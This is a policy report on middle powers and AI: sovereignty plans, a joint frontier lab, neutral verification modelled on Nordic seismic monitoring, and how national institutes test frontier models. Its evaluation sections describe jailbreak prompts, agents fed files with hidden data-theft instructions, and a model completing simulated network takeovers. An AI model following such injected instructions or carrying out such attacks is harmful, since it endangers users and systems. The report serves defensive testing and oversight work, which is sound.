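An earlier report from Brookings (2026) concluded that no country can fully separate itself from the global foundations of AI. *Middle power AI agency*, which Brookings published in September, builds on this with a plan it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would keep some independent capacity at the layers that matter most and accept dependence elsewhere. They would pool whatever needs scale, and each would control its own applications.

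The plan focuses on AI for machines and infrastructure, including power grids, railways, ports and hospitals. Chinese companies are already strong in robotics, and China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so competing on price would fail. But buyers in critical infrastructure may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. Brookings would start from Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. The approach has limits, because Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American export law.

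According to Brookings, the effort would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could close part of the gap, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget, and the EU begins repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028.

Brookings' main answer is procurement. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that to jointly developed AI systems, the €20 billion would be twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories, and it would recur every year. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did in its early years.

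The comparison makes the plan look somewhat easier than it is, because most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, and moving money to AI means buying less of something else. Leicht also warns that governments that want to protect a national champion tend to make their own staff use its products, even when they are poor. He cites French civil servants who struggle with an official video-call system before giving up and telephoning. Binding orders would have to let buyers withdraw if the product were bad.

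The plan would also be slow. Noetra expects its model for robotics around 2030, and the first gigafactories should open in mid-2028.

### A jointly owned frontier lab

In February, Leicht considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that middle powers would develop frontier AI of their own. In May, in *Cut Off*, he predicted that access to other countries' frontier models would become scarce and selective. Prompted by the June suspension, he argued in *The Moonshot* that if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on to share them, a country must own a frontier model, and that only a coalition could afford one.

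He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and warns that his figures for computing may be far out.

| Item | Leicht's estimate (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to protect political support, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
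| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The total averages $125 billion a year, slightly less than Meta alone expects to invest in 2026. A company run like today's frontier labs would do the work, with a senior official from each country linking it to their government. Members would hand over most of their contribution at the start, so that none could take it back and leave.

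*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures make the same proposal look much cheaper than Leicht's total does, but they cover only one run and one cluster, and a lab needs many experiments and failed attempts for each model it releases. Leicht's total is therefore the better guide to what a government would have to spend.

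They also disagree about whether a failed project would be worth anything. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would still leave behind trained researchers, good datasets and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks a near miss would be a waste, because a second-rate model won't replace frontier models if Washington restricts access to them, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. His view is too strict, because a hospital that loses its main AI system is better off with a weaker one than with none. It also seems inconsistent with his own advice in February to keep Mistral as a fallback.

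Leicht's January and June arguments fit together as a first choice and a fallback. In both, he puts national interest first and doubts that foreigners can restrain American labs. Days after the suspension, he told 80,000 Hours that he was "not sold" on the joint lab and still preferred an alliance in which the United States builds the models and its partners supply what it lacks. He would change his mind if governments truly wanted the project and Washington blocked access deals or chip exports to allied data centres. He expects it will never happen.

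The fallback shares two problems that Leicht found in the embargo plan. First, the lab would need American chips, so members would have to threaten to use their own chokepoints to keep Washington from stopping the sales. Leicht argues that they would be asking only for trade to continue, which is a much smaller demand than a halt to AI development. Second, Washington could tempt members away one at a time, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join.

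Delay also raises the price, by at least $100 billion every six months according to Leicht's estimate. A large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a government that waited to see whether the access deals worked would pay $300–400 billion more.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests a cheaper way to test whether the same countries can work together. They could first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. If the group fell apart, it would do so before its members had spent $500 billion.

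### Loss of control elsewhere

Supporters of outside pressure can object that none of this would matter if an American or Chinese company lost control of a superintelligence. Patching and DNA screening are designed to stop people who misuse AI, and a system far more capable than its makers could probably get round them.

Leicht's reply is mostly about feasibility. He acknowledges that some advocates consider preventing extinction the top priority for any small country, but answers that nobody has had much success persuading governments of this. He concludes that effort at home achieves more, even for people who fear extinction, because pressure from abroad won't work.

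This argument depends on the chance of success being almost zero. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a campaign of outside pressure has a 1% chance of preventing it, the campaign would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Leicht therefore also needs his claim that such campaigns do damage by provoking Washington and discrediting safety work. If he is right about the backlash, a small chance of success is not enough on its own to justify a campaign.

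Resilience could also make a slowdown more useful, because countries with defence programmes already running could use the extra time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that shifting computing power from frontier research to adoption and "societal hardening" would probably work well if countries could coordinate it. But he doubted that the six-month pause campaigners requested in 2023 would have achieved much, because governments would not have used the time to prepare.

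Building strength at home could also help middle powers regain influence. In Forethought's plan for shaping how a superintelligence behaves, they would first keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI improves rapidly. Leicht likewise allows that middle powers in a strong position might one day affect AI development. Neither idea helps if people lose control of AI before middle powers have built up that strength.

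### One more developer in the race

Another worry is that a joint frontier lab would add a competitor to an already dangerous race. Leicht reported in January that safety advocates had hesitated to support European frontier development for this reason, which he dismissed as a bad one.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that many leading researchers dislike the secrecy of current labs, so a responsible public project could recruit them. Other labs would then have to improve their conduct to compete for staff. They also argue that control by several governments would make it harder for any one government to misuse the technology. Leicht adds that a publicly funded lab would be under less pressure to sell addictive or socially harmful products.

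The recruitment argument may be right but is untested, and Leicht's plan for a lab weakens it. His lab would copy the structure of existing frontier labs, hire their staff partly for the methods they bring, and try to match the leaders within about two years. His budget has no separate item for safety. A lab under that pressure would have the same reasons as its rivals to cut corners, and any later agreement to slow down would need the consent of one more party.

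The objection is much weaker against the rest of the programme. Faster patching and DNA screening don't advance the frontier at all. Brookings' industrial models might advance it slightly, but software that runs a port or a power grid doesn't need to match the best American systems at AI research.

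## The case for serving as neutral testers and verifiers

Supporters of a neutral role want countries without frontier labs to offer trusted technical services: independent evaluation of AI models, verification of agreements, data on AI incidents, and a place for rivals to talk. The United States and China may need outside testers and verifiers because neither will take the other's word. A middle power acting alone can't enforce an embargo or pay for a frontier lab, but it can employ engineers to do this work.

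Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a request for proposals with an October 2026 deadline, offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can make AI safer. Astralis sees roles for these countries as third-party evaluators and as neutral parties for verifying agreements. It also looks beyond neutral roles, inviting projects on building and using leverage, and one of its advisers, Anton Leicht, puts national resilience first.

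Tran, the London School of Economics scholar who expects auditors and certifiers to gain authority over AI, compares the technology with medicines. Regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they work, because they trust the trials, the disclosure rules and the monitoring after sale. Tran doubts that tools for explaining a model's output could replace such procedures, because different tools can give contradictory answers. Of the three strategies Tran describes for middle powers, only mediating between rival sets of rules does much to help the rivals. The other two, hedging and selective alignment, mainly protect a country's own freedom of choice.

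### Why rivals and buyers might want a third party

An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, could look for chip designs, model weights (a model's trained parameters) and security flaws to exploit later, as well as violations. If either reported a violation, the accused government could dismiss the report as politically motivated. An inspector from a third country has less use for stolen secrets and less to gain from a false accusation, so both sides have less reason to refuse entry.

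The United States and China distrust each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each government sees the other as the problem. There is also a gap in expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing has no evaluator of frontier AI risks with clear authority. A third country could help with the testing, but it couldn't give a Chinese evaluator that authority.

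Most of what buyers know about a model comes from the company selling it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely partly on developers' reports about their own systems, and warns that such reports don't replace outside verification. Some Chinese experts agree. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation of a model's most troubling abilities before release and for tests that third parties can replicate.

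Foreign governments and hospitals could use independent test results even if Washington and Beijing never reached any agreement. That makes testing a safer investment than verification, if testers can get access to the models.

### What a verifier would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates the computing a country declares from computing it might hide. For declared computing, a verifier would confirm that models were produced as claimed and that their test results are genuine. The verifier would also need to account for all the work done in known data centres and look for secret ones.

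| Claim to check | Possible method | Can an outsider do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says | Site visits and counts; chips that report their own location | Yes at declared sites, if the owner allows visits |
| Nobody has run a forbidden training run | Inspectors, monitoring devices, limits on the links between chips | Not reliably |
| A model's test results are genuine | Repeating the tests | Yes, if the developer gives access |
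| There are no hidden data centres | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Only in part |

Outside oversight of chip sites already exists. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a paper by the American consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, reports that the US Commerce Department has approved the firm as the third-party security consultant for a group of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. The paper recommends making such oversight a permanent part of chip exports and discloses the firm's interest in that outcome. The arrangement shows that outsiders can be allowed to check a data centre, but this firm needed the US government's approval, so China would hardly consider it neutral.

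Inspectors visiting a site can't detect chips that smugglers have taken elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* sought research on changes to chips or their software, including ways to verify a chip's location.

Training runs are harder to check because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put inspectors in declared data centres and continuously monitor how the chips are used. It could also slow the connections between chips. This would hinder training more than answering questions, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions requires much less exchange.

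A determined government could try to evade such limits by spreading training over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this as a core difficulty, along with better algorithms, which let a developer achieve more with fewer chips. According to the paper, many agreements could probably still be verified, even at short notice, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries.

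Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build another centre that both sides had inspected. This shared centre could process confidential records and reveal only whether they matched what a country had declared. A third country would be an obvious choice to host it.

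Anyone with access to a model can easily repeat a test, but it is harder to prove that the model an institute tested is the one the developer later sold. Dong suggests using records that reveal any tampering and cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights or data.

If such proofs become reliable, rivals could check each other directly and would need a go-between less. But they would still have to trust the devices that produce the records, and each would suspect devices made by the other. Third countries could help design and inspect these devices. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise stresses the need for research that both sides trust, and cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

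### Sweden, Norway and the nuclear test ban

The strongest precedent is the work of Swedish and Norwegian seismologists on a nuclear test ban. Underground tests were the main obstacle to a ban because they can look like earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. The network would have failed to identify about a tenth of five-kiloton events (equivalent to 5,000 tons of conventional explosive), and inspectors would have had to visit those sites. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union expected 20 such cases a year and the United States 100. The network was never built, and the 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground explosions.

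In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large seismic array in Norway because the geology there is well suited to recording Soviet explosions. An array combines signals from many seismometers, with small time delays, so that waves from one direction reinforce each other while background noise largely does not. This one had 22 clusters of instruments across 110 kilometres, and the agreement allowed open sharing of the data. The Norwegian research group that ran the array, NORSAR, took its name from it. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by NORSAR scientists Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes this history.

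Sweden's main contribution was organisation. After an expert meeting in 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Throughout the group's 20 years, Swedes chaired it and NORSAR's Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary.

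The GSE had a basic design by March 1978. More than fifty stations would send brief summaries of every signal to international data centres, and full recordings only on request. The group tested its ideas globally in 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries and data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A larger trial began in 1995 and had 60 participating countries by its end in 2000. Poorer countries contributed too, and a United Nations report on the group's work lists experts from Kenya, Peru and Zambia.

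In 1976, the United States reduced the Norwegian array from 22 clusters to seven because of a budget cut. NORSAR's scientists then built a much smaller array, their best-known invention, using instruments the Americans no longer needed. It had six sensors spread over an area two kilometres across, but its estimates of where a tremor had started were typically within 30 kilometres of those from the whole Nordic network. Several other countries copied the design.

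The Norwegians also helped settle a dispute between the superpowers. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some in Washington suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. But the rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size. NORSAR developed more reliable estimates using a different kind of seismic wave, as the American seismologist Otto Nuttli had suggested.

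In 1988 the American and Soviet governments let each other's experts measure an explosion on site. The yields were similar, but the usual method, applied to Norwegian recordings, gave magnitude 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. NORSAR's alternative estimate for the Soviet test was consistent with the treaty limit. Ringdal and his co-authors report that the controversy then ended. They were describing their own work, and the on-site measurements deserve some of the credit, but this is still a good example of a small country's expertise making a false accusation less likely.

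### What the precedent needed

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, 20 years after the GSE first met and 28 years after the agreement on the Norwegian array. The treaty still isn't in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network still detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

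The scientific work could not lead to a treaty until the politics changed. The Soviet Union had been cautious about sharing data until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 its ambassador endorsed the exchange of full recordings, and Soviet experts visited NORSAR the following year. Negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and the negotiators could use a system that scientists had been testing for ten years.

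The United States also paid for much of the work on detecting nuclear tests. It had spent about $450 million on research by 1970 and later financed the main international data centre. Norway's NORSAR couldn't afford to host one. Middle powers that want to verify AI agreements could likewise have the expertise but need US funding.

The treaty's technical secretariat collects and processes the data but leaves each member state to judge whether a country has cheated. A neutral body for AI could divide the work the same way, so that it would not have to accuse a superpower.

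The GSE's two levels of data could also be a model for reporting AI incidents. Countries would send short notices of all serious incidents to a shared centre and provide detailed records only on request, so that developers would not have to reveal a weakness before fixing it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a narrower system that the two governments are considering, in which they would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Other countries would learn of these incidents only if the two governments chose to tell them.

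But AI is much harder for a neutral verifier to check than nuclear testing. Seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission. To know what the chips in a data centre are doing, an outsider needs to enter it or get data from inside. In 2020 Russian regulations stopped a jointly established array on the Kola Peninsula from sending data to NORSAR, which could still use its own instruments in Norway. A country checking Russian data centres would have had no equivalent instruments outside Russia to use instead.

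The other problem is that AI could change beyond recognition in 20 years, which is a reason to develop verification methods before there is a treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together now on the technical capacity for verification.

### Singapore as a convener

Singapore has tried to become a place where American and Chinese AI experts can work together. In 2025 it gathered researchers from both countries and elsewhere to write the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document sorts research into three areas, which are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Astralis presents the Consensus as an example of how middle powers have already made AI development safer.

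The Consensus shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on which problems deserve attention, and the contacts they make may be useful later. But its list of research priorities binds no government or company, and it is hard to name a US or Chinese government decision that it changed.

Singapore's advantages as a host are difficult to copy. Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, notes that Google, Meta and Salesforce have research centres there alongside Alibaba and Huawei. Low attributes this success partly to wealth, efficient government and an exceptional geopolitical position, and suggests that other countries look for their own specialities.

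A good host also can't make its guests agree. Singapore hosted Donald Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The United States and China are currently meeting on AI without a third country as host. Lim and Kok's article shows the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier arriving for talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in September 2026. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI.

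*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that understanding will work. The Oxford Martin School expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, so the understanding would be an awkward starting point for neutral verifiers. Wider cooperation is not assured either. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president preferred a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. Asia Society expects several overlapping channels to develop over at least one to two years, including contacts between expert bodies. Third countries would have the best chance of contributing to those expert contacts.

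### Can a dependent country be neutral?

Few of the countries that might serve as verifiers are independent of both superpowers. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Singapore depends heavily on trade with China. Brookings warns that relying on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's political and strategic systems to decisions made abroad. An institute might hesitate to report an American violation if its country's hospitals could then lose their AI systems.

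The United States and China are also looking for partners, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of their efforts. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times. China would therefore have reason to doubt inspectors from any of those eight partners.

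Norway's history offers a partial answer. Norway was a NATO member, and the United States paid for its array to watch Soviet tests, yet Soviet scientists worked with NORSAR. They could study its published methods, and a data centre in Moscow could analyse recordings independently. NORSAR's work on the size of Soviet tests also contradicted a suspicion in Washington, which was good evidence that American funding had not determined its conclusions.

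According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that the array had detected every test. It had even picked up a small explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, although an analyst left it out of the published bulletin.

Rivals can therefore accept work from a country that isn't neutral if they can repeat it themselves. Repeating the work will be harder with AI, because companies won't publish their weights the way NORSAR shared its recordings. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else secret. That protects the companies, but the parties must then place more trust in whoever does the checking.

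Mixed teams would help testers resist political pressure. The GSE had a chairman from non-aligned Sweden, a secretary from a NATO country and data centres in both superpowers. An AI inspection team could include countries with different political alignments and require all of them to approve the measurements. Washington or Beijing could still pressure one member, but it would have to persuade the others too, and any member that refused to sign would have to give technical reasons.

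## Whether a country without a lab can test frontier models

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute measured how well Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not on general sale, could attack computer networks. By late September the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute. A country without a frontier lab can therefore build the skill to test frontier models, but it can't guarantee access to them. Most other governments in this position have published tests only of models that were already available.

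### How an evaluation works

The choice of tests depends on the decision they will inform. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs different tests from a security agency worried about cyberattacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA advises teams with few resources to work out first which results would change the decision. They can then run light tests and test further only where those find something.

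Next, the team defines what it will measure. "Cyber ability" is too vague to test, but "taking over a small company's network without human help" is specific enough. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), asks evaluators to choose this definition in advance and explain why their tasks fit it.

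The team can write its own tasks or use a public benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions. Benchmarks are cheap, but a developer may have trained its model on the answers, or the best models may all score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish them. New tasks require subject experts and often native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a copyright prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that made no sense as a test in Canada because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

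Elicitation means getting the model to show what it can do. A confusing prompt, a missing tool or a small computing budget can make a capable model look harmless, so testers try different instructions and settings. They must use separate questions for this tuning and for the final score, or they will fit their method to the test. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a handful set aside for first experiments.

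A computer can easily score some answers, such as whether a model found a hidden password. For open-ended answers, teams increasingly use a second AI model as a judge, and people check a sample of its decisions. Clear yes-or-no questions help the judge. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and gave the judge 5 to 15 such questions per task. They also counted the cases in which an agent failed before reaching the risky step, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it.

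A model may answer the same question differently each time, even with its randomness setting at zero. Testers therefore repeat their runs and report a margin of error. They also read transcripts to check whether the model looked up the answer online or found it in a file left in the test environment.

The team reports the model version, the settings and the provider, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when served by different providers. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding anything that would help attackers, such as successful ways around safeguards.

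| Step | Staff | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Policy staff, subject experts | Almost none | None |
| Building tasks | Subject experts, engineers, native speakers | Little | Any similar model, for trials |
| Elicitation | Experienced AI engineers | Often the largest cost | Many queries, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Scoring | Engineers, human reviewers | Moderate if an AI model is the judge | Full transcripts |
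| Estimating uncertainty | A statistician | Repeated runs | The same model version throughout |
| Reporting | Technical writers, a security reviewer | Almost none | Freedom to publish |

A lack of expertise or authority can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects, including a study of fetal ultrasound that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans but lacked expertise and authority over the work, and no African institution designed the study or did the analysis.

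### What each level of access allows

Anyone can query a model once it is on sale. That access is enough to test how the model behaves in a local language, whether its safeguards hold and how it compares with rivals. It doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do.

Open-weight models are an exception. A team can download one, run it as often as its computers allow, and study the model's internal workings.

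Pre-deployment access lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them. The best example is the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports in a commentary that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release. This is influence in the strict sense if OpenAI would not have found the same flaws itself. But the developer decides how long the testers get and which version they see, and it may change the model afterwards.

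Inside access also lets a tester examine a closed model's parameters, its internal signals while it runs, or its training records. A tester with this access could check whether the training data included the benchmark, or look for signs that the model recognises a test. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough for many rigorous audits. None of the African benchmarking projects they studied had documented access to the internals of a proprietary system or to any model before its release.

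### Britain's evaluation of Mythos

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute ran each challenge about five times and allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run.

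Separate challenges don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who let it use more could probably have got further.

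Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often Mythos would succeed. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But a single success proves that a model can do a task, so a few expensive tests can still settle an important question.

A failure proves much less than a success. In April, Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

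The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would beat good defences.

The institute could run these tests because Anthropic chose to share the model. CEPA's commentary says that the institute's recruits from Google DeepMind and other labs helped it win companies' trust. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

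CEPA's commentary also says that the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge Mythos's safety. If so, the other NAAIMES members outside the United States (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) had no such access. This claim comes from one commentator and covers only safety testing, not the wider access that Anthropic gave for repairing software.

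A cooperation agreement with a developer doesn't guarantee access to its models. Japan's institute signed memoranda with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*), but CEPA says the institute did not get access to Mythos. The institute has still measured other models' ability to develop attack code. On a 16-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80.

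### Joint tests by national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members and has published the results of three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed in 2025. Singapore and South Korea later ran a separate test together.

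| Test | Models | Who ran them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in ten languages, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore; Australia and Japan each ran one language independently | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | One large closed model, one smaller open model | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
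| Agents: cyberattacks, 2025 | Two open models | UK, EU and Australia | 119 tasks, about 10 attempts each |
| Agents: data leaks in routine work, 2026 | Two closed models, one open model | Singapore and South Korea, separately | 12 scenarios, 10 runs per model |

The language test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Its prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. Surprisingly, English scored about 8 points below the best other language on privacy for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

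The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, usually because the model being tested opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Vij and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is a useful baseline but people still need to check its results.

Agents did worse. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave them tasks such as obtaining a fake passport, or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to steal data. One model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because agents could also fail harmless tasks by refusing or by using a tool incorrectly. The AI judges were also less reliable than in the language test, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

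In the cyberattack test, changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, and extra computing stopped helping before 1 million tokens. Less than a year later, Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a small institute can't assume that last year's testing budget is enough to measure what a new model can do.

Some members did much more of this work than others. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada translated, reviewed and analysed, but there is no record of either running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks, which Singapore ran and scored with its own tools. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice errors in a scoring system they did not control. Adan and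 colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

Singapore and South Korea avoided this problem in 2026 by each building a complete test system. They shared the scenarios, the models, the AI judge and the scoring criteria. On the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, one model completed 58.3% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system but only 35.0% in South Korea's. For the other models, and on the Korean scenarios, the gap was less than 5 percentage points. A government that had seen only one of the results would have been too confident in it. An institute can therefore contribute by independently repeating tests, even if it discovers nothing new.

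The guidance that NAAIMES published in July 2026 covers only the simpler part of this work: automated tests that already exist, mostly those that measure what models can do. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether AI makes people better at causing harm. Those omissions include most of what a government would need to judge a model like Mythos. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

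Members are also beginning to work in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 of their researchers and engineers. The Japanese institute presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan, and the South Korean institute presented attacks on models that handle images and sound as well as text. They also discussed testing across languages and cultures. Japan's announcement doesn't mention a signed agreement or a plan for joint tests, so the workshop is better evidence of interest than of added capacity.

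### What a small team can do: an illustration

Suppose a team of three wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers in their country's language. They send 400 prompts and get 20 dangerous answers, a rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±2.1 points, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough for many purchasing decisions.

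If the team followed the rule of thumb and kept only a quarter of its prompts for the final score, that score would rest on 100 prompts and have a margin of about ±4.3 points. The team should therefore decide how many prompts it needs for the final score before it starts tuning.

Comparing two languages is harder. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in English and 8% in the national language, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of prompts needed in each language is approximately:

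(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

With only 400 prompts per language, the team would miss the difference about six times in ten and might then wrongly report that the chatbot was equally safe in both languages. This calculation assumes separate prompts for each language. Translating the same prompts can reduce the number needed if the chatbot tends to fail on the same prompts in both languages.

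The workload is manageable. Two languages would produce about 2,120 answers, which one person could read in roughly two weeks at two minutes per answer. Ten languages would take about nine weeks of reading in total and require readers fluent in each language.

If an AI judge grades the answers and is biased, using more prompts won't correct the bias. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts in English and 8% in the national language. If the judge catches 90% of the English failures but only half of the others, the measured rates will be 4.5% and 4%, and the model will look safer in the language where it is less safe. A small team of native speakers can find this error by reading a sample of the answers, including those the judge passed. A foreign institute with far more computing power but no speakers of the language would probably miss it.

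The team could not establish this way whether the model can help build a weapon or take over a network. Testing for those abilities requires specialist tasks, far more computing power and often a version of the model without safeguards.

### Late tests, altered behaviour and lost access

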